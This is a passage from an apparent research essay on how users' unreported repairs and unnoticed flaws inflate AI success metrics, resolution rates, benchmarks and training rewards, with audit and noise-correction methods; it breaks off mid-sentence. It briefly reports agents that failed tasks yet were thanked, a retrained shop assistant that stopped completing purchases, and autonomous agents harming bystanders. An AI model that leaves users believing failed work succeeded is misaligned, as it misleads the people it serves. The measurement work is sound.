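The evidence for training on corrections is more favourable when the method is less crude. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied their token-level comparison to 14,000 WildChat conversations without separating complaints from other replies. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, two of which don't depend on a judge's taste. Its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which checks by program whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Three other models also improved on IFEval, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. These gains are small, and the largest improvement in the study, 8.2 points for Qwen3-4B, was on a test judged by a language model. Qwen3-4B also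 got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding tasks.

### Deciding which corrections to trust

A correction that surprises the model may be especially valuable, or it may be wrong. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, call this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma" and argue that a model can't resolve it by itself. Their system, UNO, handles the two kinds of correction differently:

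1. A language model turns the user's messages into short rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical language", and revises the original answer to follow them. The two answers form a preference pair.
2. UNO groups similar requests and rules together.
3. For each request, the model predicts the rules without seeing the user's messages. UNO measures how far the predictions are from the real rules.
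4. If the average distance in a group is small, UNO trains an add-on to the model that answers such requests directly. It keeps the add-on only if its answers beat the original model's in a test.
5. If the distance is large or the add-on fails, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic comments on the model's draft, and the unchanged model revises it.

On tasks with short requests and long answers, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 74.4 to 77.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same preference data lowered it to 70.0, and DPO to 70.4. Ordinary fine-tuning did help on tasks with short answers. Simulated users supplied the feedback in these tests. UNO also did better than the alternatives on real WildChat logs, but a reward model judged those answers, and that model could have the weakness that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe.

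UNO applies the most caution to corrections that the model could not have predicted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect these to be the most useful, because they contain information the model lacks. A critic is a reasonable compromise, since a mistaken comment can spoil one answer but doesn't change the model. With the critic, responses take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

### Mouse movements and gaze

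Many users never write down what they think of an answer, but how they read it may partly reveal their opinion. Chang and colleagues predicted crowd workers' preferences from their mouse movements and gaze. They found that people tended to spend longer on the answer they liked and read further into it. With long answers, the mouse followed the eyes closely because people had to scroll. Mouse data without gaze predicted the preferred answer 62.7% of the time, and gaze without mouse data 60.9%.

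The best accuracy figure, 64%, is probably somewhat too high because the researchers selected the 50 most informative measurements using all their data, including the cases they then tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%, still above the 55% for a model that had only the text.

They used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10. Preferences predicted from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, those from mouse and gaze data by 0.19, and those from mouse data without gaze by 0.35. Gaze may have added noise, because ordinary webcams track eyes imprecisely. In a small check with 30 requests and one model, human raters also preferred the answers after training with mouse and gaze data to those after training with text alone, but the raters agreed only weakly with each other.

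Such data could reveal some dissatisfaction that users don't express. But reading time is ambiguous, since a person may linger on an answer because it looks suspicious. Someone who believes a false answer may also read it just as they would a true one. The method also intrudes on privacy, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent.

### Corrections that never reach the log

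All the methods that learn from conversations work only if the user writes something after the flawed answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues could not use about 6,000 of their 20,000 conversations because the user had left after one answer. Wang and colleagues also discard such conversations, and Chen and colleagues leave out the last action of every game. Learning from edits requires software with access to the edited version, which a chat window usually doesn't have.

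In the earlier example with a first-attempt success rate of 60%, users noticed the flaws in 20 of every 40 faulty outputs. If they explain half of these to the model and fix or abandon the rest without comment, developers receive corrections for only ten of the 40. A method that learns only from complaints ignores the other 30. A method that also looks for signs of approval may treat some of them as good answers. Chen and colleagues instructed their feedback-classifying model to count it as positive feedback if the user simply moves on to the next stage. This did little harm in a game where players could see every mistake. But if the programmer repairs the first function without telling the model and then asks for the quarterly version, the faulty function becomes an example to imitate.

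*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how much damage this can do when a model trains on its users' reactions every night. In a simulated online shop, some customers gave up politely, with messages such as "thank you so much for trying to help me". A separate model that classified the reactions labelled a few of these as approval. In three of five runs, the shopping assistant trained on them the first night, stopped completing purchases and never recovered. Kongsilp then had the classifier first check whether the customer had given a clear verdict. This cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it classified as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs then did well for two weeks, but they had only about two usable examples a day and got steadily worse over the following six weeks.

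Better reading of reactions did not help when customers couldn't check the result. In a second simulation, an assistant changed airline bookings and shop orders in a database that the customers never saw. Customers often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations the reader accepted as successes were failures. After 30 days of training on the accepted conversations, the larger of two small assistants completed 2% of airline tasks, down from 25%, while the same model trained on the true outcomes reached 35%. Overall scores fell from 23% to 13% even with the true outcomes, so mistaken thanks don't explain the whole decline. Better recording would not have added corrections to these logs, because the customers did not know there was anything to correct.

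## How compensation distorts evaluation

A company that never trains on its users' reactions still has to measure how well its model works. Most of its measures come from the same logs, so a flawed response can also count as a success here if the user repaired it or didn't notice the flaw. The results influence which model the company releases and, in customer service, what its clients pay.

### Conversations counted as resolved

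Companies often judge a customer-service chatbot by its resolution rate, the share of conversations it settles without human staff. *Autonomous Resolution*, a glossary entry by Intercom, which sells the support agent Fin, distinguishes two kinds of resolution. A "hard" resolution usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved. A "soft" resolution requires only that the customer leave without asking for more help.

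Fin's users know these as confirmed and assumed resolutions. A contributor to the Intercom community forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* explains that Intercom assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence from the customer, and deducts it if the customer reopens the conversation. Some silent customers have what they needed, but others have given up or found the answer elsewhere.

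Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, 250 customers confirm a solution, 450 stop replying and 300 ask for a person. If silence counts as a resolution, the resolution rate is 70%. If 40% of the silent customers still have their problem, the true rate is 52%, and if all of them do, it is 25%. The log doesn't record whether the silent customers' problems were solved, so we can't tell from it which rate is right.

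Staff can also correct a model's mistakes. In the same thread, bosbeest, an Intercom customer, complained in February 2025 that when colleagues saw a wrong answer from Fin, they sent the right one before the person could ask for help. The person had no reason to write again, so Intercom counted an assumed resolution and charged for it. The other contributor agrees that this can happen, because only a reply from the person stops the 24-hour clock. bosbeest's company then pays both its staff to correct Fin and Intercom for the resolution.

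Another forum member reported in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026) that many of Fin's assumed resolutions had solved nothing. A third asked in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) about people who return through another channel, since the deduction applies only if they reopen the same conversation. These complaints from individual customers don't establish how common the problem is.

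A confirmed resolution may not mean that the customer's problem was solved. A forum member, aestandante, described customers who answered Fin with "ok" or "okay thanks" although they had more to ask. A member of Fin's support team replied that Fin can treat such an answer as confirmation and close the conversation. Even customers who sincerely confirm a resolution can judge only what they can see. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an assistant that had failed to change their bookings. Intercom has also introduced charges for "outcomes", which it counts when Fin completes an action it was set up to perform. A completed action is easier to verify than a resolution inferred from a customer's silence, but a completed refund may still be for the wrong amount.

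### Experienced users in an A/B test

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old model or the new one, so the two groups are alike. But if the users are existing customers, both groups have learned workarounds for the old model and bring them to the test. The success rates below are invented.

| | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users in the first week | 85% | 82% | −3 points |
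| Experienced users after several months | 85% | 90% | +5 points |
| Newcomers with ordinary wording | 60% | 80% | +20 points |

A model that is better for everyone in the long run would fail a one-week test on existing customers, because they are still writing prompts for its predecessor.

Users' checking habits also carry over to new models. In the earlier example, with q = 0.6, d = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the old model has an apparent success rate of 96%. Suppose the new model is better (q = 0.7), but users don't yet know how to fix its mistakes, so r falls to 0.6 and the apparent success rate falls to 94%. The comparison can also err in the new model's favor, if users trust it more and notice fewer of its flaws.

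The size of this distortion probably varies by task. In the game with abstract shapes, practice hardly helped people play with the old model. In the image experiments by Jahani and colleagues, old prompts worsened the new model's results in copying but not noticeably in logo design.

Users may also need far longer to learn to use a tool than a typical test lasts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests (sets of code changes that colleagues can review before merging) per engineer. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools. The estimated gain was 51% after three months, 55% after six and 99% after nine. A test of a few weeks would have found little more than the initial 12%.

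But the later gain isn't necessarily due to learning. Three new versions of Claude came out during the study, and developers' use of AI rose steeply at the same time. When He and colleagues added a fictitious release in August 2025 to their statistical model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they couldn't separate the developers' growing experience from improvements in the models. Developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI use, which exaggerates the apparent benefit of experience.

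### Benchmarks built from logged prompts

Prompts from real users make a benchmark more realistic, but they also reflect what those users have learnt about a particular model. CursorBench takes its tasks from sessions by Cursor's engineers. If those engineers have learnt how to phrase requests for Cursor's agent, the benchmark could favour models that respond well to the same phrasing.

The model in the earlier example succeeded on 77.5% of logged prompts but only 60% of prompts in ordinary wording. A rival that succeeds on 75% of both would lose on the logged prompts, even though it would do 15 percentage points better for someone who has used neither model. The log also contains too few of the tasks that users stopped attempting because the first model always failed at them, so the rival gets little credit if it can do them.

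Conversations with several messages are even harder to reuse. In the invoice example, the programmer complains that a bill from 31 January falls due on 31 February. That complaint makes no sense if the new model wrote the function correctly. Developers can keep the old model's faulty answer in the conversation, but then they are testing how well the new model repairs the old model's mistake.

The size of this bias is uncertain, and the replay of DALL-E 2 users' prompts found no sign of it.

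The evidence is clearer that scores depend on who writes the user's messages. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves customers played by a language model. The researchers kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Some of the difference may arise because newer models had seen the benchmark in training.

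### Requests spread over several messages

Most benchmarks give the model a complete request in one message. Real users often leave out details and add them later, and models handle this much less well. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete requests for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then says in later messages how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

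The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received a request in pieces than when they received it all at once. Their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to guess missing details, answer too early and then rely on that answer even when new information contradicted it.

Laban and colleagues also tested whether repeating the information helps. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

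| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| As a list of all the pieces, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece at a time, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating everything in the same chat recovered only about half the loss. Listing the same pieces in a new chat worked almost as well as the original request. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to gather their requirements and start a new chat, and mention that some Cursor users already recommend doing so often.

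This compensation is easy to miss in a log, which contains one chat that the user left without complaint and another in which the model succeeded at once. If silence counts as success, both chats count as successes. Conventional benchmarks use complete requests, so they likewise measure how well GPT-4o does after the user has gathered all the details.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated user never corrects the model's wrong assumptions. Real users often do, so the 39% loss is closer to what users would see if they never corrected the model than to what they end up with. But Laban and colleagues think real losses are larger, because the simulated user never gives up and always supplies every detail. Both arguments are reasonable, and which effect is larger must depend on how persistent the users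 are.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't solve the problem, because users' messages are ambiguous. They propose a second model that rewrites the messages as a complete instruction. Later results count against their claim about training. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training a model to hold back when it lacks information improved its result on these tests from 62.6% to 75.1%. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onwards, the average loss had shrunk to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

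*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found the loss, even when models can look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on follow-ups, though this may be because the follow-up questions were harder.

### Simulated users and real ones

Developers often test agents with simulated users because they are cheap and repeatable. If simulated users behave differently from people, the agent's score partly reflects that difference. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, using τ-bench's 165 shopping and airline tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

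The simulated customers were easier to serve. About half of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to supply all their details at once. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, for instance by offering an email address instead of an order number, while people did so in 8.4% of theirs and were more likely to complain. Simulated customers therefore seem to compensate for the agent's difficulties more than real ones do, although Zhou and colleagues counted changes of approach by matching words and didn't check whether the agent had made a mistake first.

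The comparison also shows that users can lower a score. The same agent did worse with people, who gave incomplete information and lost patience, than with a cooperative program. The first-attempt success rate q therefore depends on the user as well as the model. It may be low in deployment because users left something essential out of their requests, and a benchmark may produce a high q because it uses requests that few people would write.

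Seshadri and colleagues found that the effect differs between groups of people. Their GPT-4o agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one simulated customer would give a single figure for both groups.

Their errors were larger at some levels of difficulty than in the overall averages. They chose three tasks at each of six levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. The average with simulated customers was thus 50%, close to the 45.2% with all American participants. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Each level was based on only five runs per task, so regression to the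 mean probably explains part of this pattern.

Real participants can also be wrong about the outcome. τ-bench checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state. Of the conversations that failed this check in Zhou's study, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. If 63.6% of all conversations passed, participants would have considered a similar share successful, about 68%, while disagreeing with the check in nearly half of all conversations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what people care about, and some tasks do have several acceptable solutions. But the participants couldn't see the database, so they may not have noticed some of the failures.

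Simulated users also tend to stay interested when real users don't. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A language model was given each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified both this message and the real one. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages showed that the customer was considering the offer, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. The simulated messages were much closer to the real ones for customers who eventually bought.

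Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient reduced its average bias but barely improved the contrast between buyers and non-buyers, because it made some buyers too reluctant. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues gave one simulator a more realistic persona, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Such simulators are poorly suited to testing a resolution rate that counts silent customers as satisfied, because real customers who lose interest often go silent, while simulated ones keep talking.

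### Pull requests and software releases

Software companies can also measure what their developers finish with AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. This is good evidence that the developers got more done, but it doesn't show how much they had to repair.

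A pull request contains the code as submitted, so if the programmer in the invoice example fixes the date function first, her repair is part of the output. In the study, developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1 while their pull requests doubled, so they probably spent less time on each one, which limits how long any repairs can have taken. Spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. Retries would raise that spending, but so would giving the agent longer tasks.

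Some repairs even count as extra output. The researchers estimated that bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes addressed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is mildly reassuring, but it leaves out fixes by colleagues and bugs that surfaced later.

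The stable share of reversals has a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice a flaw before they can reverse the change. Developers would reverse 2% of merged changes if 5% were faulty and they reversed 40% of those, but also if 10% were faulty and they reversed 20%. Human scrutiny did decline at this company. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviews became far more common. He and colleagues consider a sudden drop in quality unlikely but say their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

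The decline in human review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for others. Longer pull requests could account for part of the drop.

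*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared stages of software production using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. New apps became more common in app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

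Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8, as commits did, and H stays the same, Y rises to 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26.

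This human effort could include hidden repair, but also design, testing and deciding what to release. The study doesn't separate these activities, and it measures quality only indirectly, through app ratings and downloads, so the gap between 180% and 30% doesn't show how much AI-written code needed fixing. The number of commits is also an imperfect measure of what the tools contributed, because a commit that repairs an earlier one adds to the total.

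## Detecting masked failures and correcting the signal

A developer who knows that 94% of sessions ended well still doesn't know how often the model's first output was good. Finding out requires evidence beyond the outcomes, such as the first output, the user's later edits, or an independent opinion of the result. Several methods can supply this evidence, but most find repaired failures more easily than unnoticed ones.

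| Method | What it needs | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the first output | Saved outputs, and a test or judge | Repairs within the session, and any flaw the test or judge detects | Learnt wording can make the model look better than it is |
| Counting the user's effort | Messages, times and edits | Repairs that take visible work | Ordinary work leaves the same traces |
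| Following accepted work | Access to the file or database afterwards | Silent corrections, and flaws that surface later | A flaw that nobody discovers counts as good work |
| Model annotators | Whole conversations and tool records | Complaints, repetition and abandonment | Many users don't react |
| Expert audit | A random sample, and time to check it | Both kinds of masked failure | Auditors are expensive and make mistakes |
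| Comparing new and experienced users | Sign-up dates and similar tasks | Prompt adaptation | The two groups differ in other ways |
| Planted errors | Users who consent | How often users notice and repair flaws | People who expect errors check more carefully |

### First outputs and the effort that follows

A developer can score first outputs by grouping the messages that belong to one task, saving the model's first answer before the user can change it, and having a test suite, an expert or a judge model assess that answer separately from the session. In the invoice example, the session succeeds, but the first version of the function fails when tested with 31 January. A judge that can read the user's next message will catch flaws it would otherwise miss, but it will also be harsher on answers to people who complain. The developer also needs a rule for outputs that aren't attempts at the task.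 For example, if the model sensibly asks which calendar the company uses, the developer should score the answer that follows that question.

An accurate score for the whole session doesn't replace this. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Alibaba for rating users' satisfaction with a chatbot session from 1 to 5. The method adds a favourable and an unfavourable prompt to the conversation, measures how a language model's internal activations differ between the two, and converts the difference into a score using a regression on 700 sessions that experts had rated. The scores agreed with the experts' at 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.73 when the proprietary model Qwen3-Max wrote out its ratings. But someone who had to correct the model's first answer may still end up satisfied with the session as a whole, so a high score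 doesn't show that the first answer was good.

User effort is another sign of repair. A developer can measure extra messages, restarts in a new chat, the time until the user has an acceptable result, and the edit distance, which is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the final version. These measures are useful mainly for comparing models on the same kind of task. Sun and colleagues point out that a long session can mean the user is either absorbed or confused. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) found that users sent a median of ten messages per session in 36,000 sessions with the open-source coding agent OpenHands. When users normally send that many messages, one more is weak evidence of a flaw.

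Edit distance can also be a poor measure of a repair's importance. Fixing the date function changes only two lines but corrects a serious error, while renaming a variable throughout a file is a large edit that may repair nothing.

### Following accepted work

Retention measures don't detect the programmer's repair because she deleted nothing. The software must also record what she added next to the accepted lines to detect it. Someone then has to classify each change as a correction, a matter of preference or a continuation of the work, since most later changes to agents' code aren't corrections.

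A longer follow-up also reveals some flaws that the user missed. The date function seems to work for weeks, but the error message at the end of January may lead someone back to it. If the developer links bug reports and reversals to the session that produced the code, it can record the failure that went unnoticed there. This evidence comes too late for a model that trains every five hours, so it is better used to check faster signals than as a reward.

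When an agent books flights or changes databases, developers need to check the booking or the database itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 reported incidents involving deployed agents. What people could see, stop or undo depended on how much the agent did between the points where a person was involved. In some incidents with highly autonomous agents, the harm reached people who had never used the agent, so even perfect feedback from its users would have missed it. Incident reports rarely describe details such as approval requirements consistently, so developers need to log which actions the user approved, what the user could see at the time and whether anyone could reverse the result. Because the incidents come from public reports of harm or controversy, they illustrate possible failures but can't be used to estimate how often those failures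 occur.

### Model annotators and their accuracy

A developer can have a language model look for signs of repair or abandonment instead of reading every session. *TRACE* (2026) describes such a detector for agents, which examines the complete record of what the agent did, not only the messages. Its instructions list explicit signs, such as a thumbs-down, a tool error or an abandoned session, and implicit ones, such as repetition, negative sentiment and attempts to correct a misunderstanding. The detector gives a verdict and a confidence score. A second component then looks for the cause in sessions that are above a confidence threshold or have explicit signs.

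Splitting the work into steps makes annotators more consistent. Potts and Sudhof compared two models' judgments of whether a conversation had failed and how visibly. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.84 when the models worked only from a list of tags, and 0.62 when they read the transcript directly. The best check on accuracy, though, is what users report.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Each method used the user's next message to predict whether the previous answer had been marked. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying answer.

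| Method | Next message only | Plus the chatbot's answer | Plus the user's previous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, fine-tuned on the data | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.1, without examples | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| Local Outlier Factor, which looks for unusual messages | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

All the methods beat guessing, but none was close to reliable. Context helped the search for unusual messages. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER", which reveals more when read with the original request. But context made GPT-5.1 worse, apparently because it mistook a change of topic for dissatisfaction. The dataset has only 824 messages, so the small differences between the best results mean little.

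Other studies report better results, but against easier standards. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that manual reviews matched a model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. The reviewers judged satisfaction from the same conversations, using clues such as thanks or complaints about errors, so the agreement shows that people and the model interpret the text similarly, but not that either correctly identified what the user thought. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) tested frustration detection in a deployed dialogue system, where using a language model gave a 16% relative improvement in F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Frustration is a narrower target, since someone who calmly rewords a request may not be frustrated.

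Coding agents are even harder to monitor because a single session can contain tens of thousands of words of commands and results. OpenHands asked users for a star rating after each piece of work and received one for about 5% of interactions. Judge models that read the full record predicted these ratings poorly. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues predicted them better with a small model that used 15 features, including the user's sentiment, the number of messages, insufficient testing by the agent and whether the session ended with the agent submitting code.

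They then used the predictions to fill in missing ratings, with a correction based on the sessions that had real ratings. This made the confidence intervals for comparisons between versions of the agent nearly 40% narrower than in an ordinary A/B test. The correction assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, but rated sessions contained noticeably more user messages. Another limitation is that the ratings measure satisfaction, so if a programmer gives five stars to code with a hidden bug, a model trained on her ratings will learn to predict five stars for similar code.

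### A worked audit

An audit can find flaws that neither the user nor an annotator noticed, if the auditors have the expertise and time to check the work. They need to run the code, verify the facts or inspect the database, and look for signs that the user repaired the output. They should also choose sessions at random, because a sample of complaints would leave out the masked failures.

Suppose that the log of a coding assistant contains 10,000 sessions and records 9,400 as successes. Auditors examine a random 500 of these.

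| Finding | Sessions in the sample | Share | Estimate for all 9,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first output was good | 400 | 80% | 7,520 |
| The user repaired a flaw | 60 | 12% | 1,128 |
| Nobody noticed a flaw | 40 | 8% | 752 |

If the 600 recorded failures all began with a flawed output, the first-attempt success rate is 0.94 × 0.80, or about 75%, not 94%. The standard error is

0.94 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.017

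so the 95% confidence interval is about 3.3 percentage points either side, from 72% to 78%. A small sample of the recorded failures would test the remaining assumption. If a tenth of them turned out to have had good first outputs, the estimate would rise by only 0.6 points.

The audit also lets us estimate d and r, which can't be calculated from the log alone. Users noticed the flaws in the 1,128 sessions they repaired and, presumably, in the 600 recorded failures. That is 1,728 of the 2,480 flawed outputs, so d is about 0.70. They repaired 1,128 of those 1,728, so r is about 0.65.

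Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose that they detect 70% of flawed sessions (their sensitivity) and correctly pass 95% of good ones (their specificity). A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening in 1978, estimates the true share of flawed sessions, π, from the share p that the auditors flag:

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here p is 0.20, so π = 0.15/0.65 = 0.23, which means about 115 of the 500 sessions were flawed. The auditors caught 81 of them, missed about 35 and wrongly flagged 19 good ones. The first-attempt success rate falls to 0.94 × 0.77, or about 72%.

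The correction also makes the estimate less certain. Dividing by 0.65 widens the margin from 3.3 to 5.1 points, even if the auditors' error rates are known exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate those rates by giving the auditors sessions of known quality. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to judge models and include this extra uncertainty. With m₁ flawed and m₀ good sessions for calibration, and n audited sessions, the variance of π is approximately

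[p(1 − p)/n + π² · sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − π)² · spec(1 − spec)/m₀] / (sens + spec − 1)²

With 100 calibration sessions of each kind, the margin of error for the first-attempt success rate grows to about 7.6 points, so the interval runs from 65% to 80%. Even this wider interval is well below 94%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to do this calculation when cases come in clusters. Its classifier, which looked for similar pairs in reviews of scientific papers, found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. The researchers then resampled whole papers 10,000 times, varying the classifier's error rates and applying the correction each time. An audit of chat sessions should similarly resample users, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other.

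Both applications assume that the error rates are the same for all cases, which is doubtful in an audit of masked failures. A user's rewording or edit shows the auditor where to look for a repaired flaw, but an unnoticed flaw has no such hint. Users therefore probably also missed most of the 35 flaws that the auditors missed, and the count of 40 is likely to be much too low. Calibrating separately for repaired and unnoticed flaws would show the size of the undercount.

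### Newcomers and planted errors

An audit of ordinary sessions can't detect prompt adaptation, because the first output is good. To measure it, a developer can match requests from newcomers and experienced users by task and run both sets on the same model, as in prompt replay.

The two groups may differ for reasons other than practice. To avoid this problem, the developer can recruit people who have never used the model, give a random half of them several weeks of practice, and then set everyone the same new tasks.

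Planted errors measure d and r more directly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Participants agree to take part in a test in which some outputs will contain deliberate errors.
2. The software inserts known errors of several kinds into a random share of outputs.
3. The researchers record whether each participant notices the error and what they do about it.
4. The researchers reveal all the errors before anyone uses the work.

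Consent and the final step are essential, since a planted error in billing code could otherwise harm a customer. But people who have consented know that there are errors to find and will probably check more carefully than usual, so the test overestimates d. Making planted errors rare and waiting a few weeks between consent and the test should reduce this effect. The planted errors must also resemble the model's own. If they are cruder, participants will find them more easily, and the developer will underestimate how many real flaws go unnoticed.

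### Correcting the success rate and the reward

Once a developer knows how often the log is wrong, it's possible to work backwards to the model's quality. Let ρ be the probability that the log records a flawed output as a success. In the notation of the first section, ρ = 1 − d(1 − r). If the log never records a good output as a failure, the apparent success rate is S = q + (1 − q)ρ, and solving for q gives

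q = (S − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

For models A and C, whose order the apparent success rate reversed, the correction gives the following results.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent success rate S | 0.865 | 0.964 |
| The model's own ρ | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Estimated q with the model's own ρ | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Estimated q with a pooled ρ of 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Correcting each model's signal with its own error rates recovers the true values. The pooled rate leaves the models in the wrong order and widens the gap between them from 10 points to 37. No pooled rate could fix the order, because the formula would apply the same increasing function to both values of S.

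Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in a real comparison. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro biology questions. But the judge model, Mistral Large, was much worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers for Gemma than for Qwen, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with shared judge error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19.4 to 49.3 that excluded the true difference.

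Using separate error rates in the same formula removed the false certainty, but widened the interval to between 63.5 points behind and 52.8 ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from a hand-labelled sample for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the average. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises developers to report how well the judge performs on each model and to make weaker claims when it performs badly.

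Estimates from users' feedback are similarly unstable when ρ is close to 1. If a developer planted 200 errors to estimate ρ for model C, users would repair or miss about 182, and about 18 would be recorded as failures. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share of planted errors recorded as failures could be anywhere from 5% to 13%. The corresponding estimates of q run from 0.28 to 0.72, so the developer couldn't tell whether C was better or worse than A.

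The same arithmetic can correct a reward. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to train a classifier on labels that are wrong at known rates. They replace the usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce, with one whose average over the random label errors equals the loss on the true labels. Applied to a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, their formula leaves a recorded success at 1 and changes a recorded failure to −ρ/(1 − ρ). A flawed output then earns

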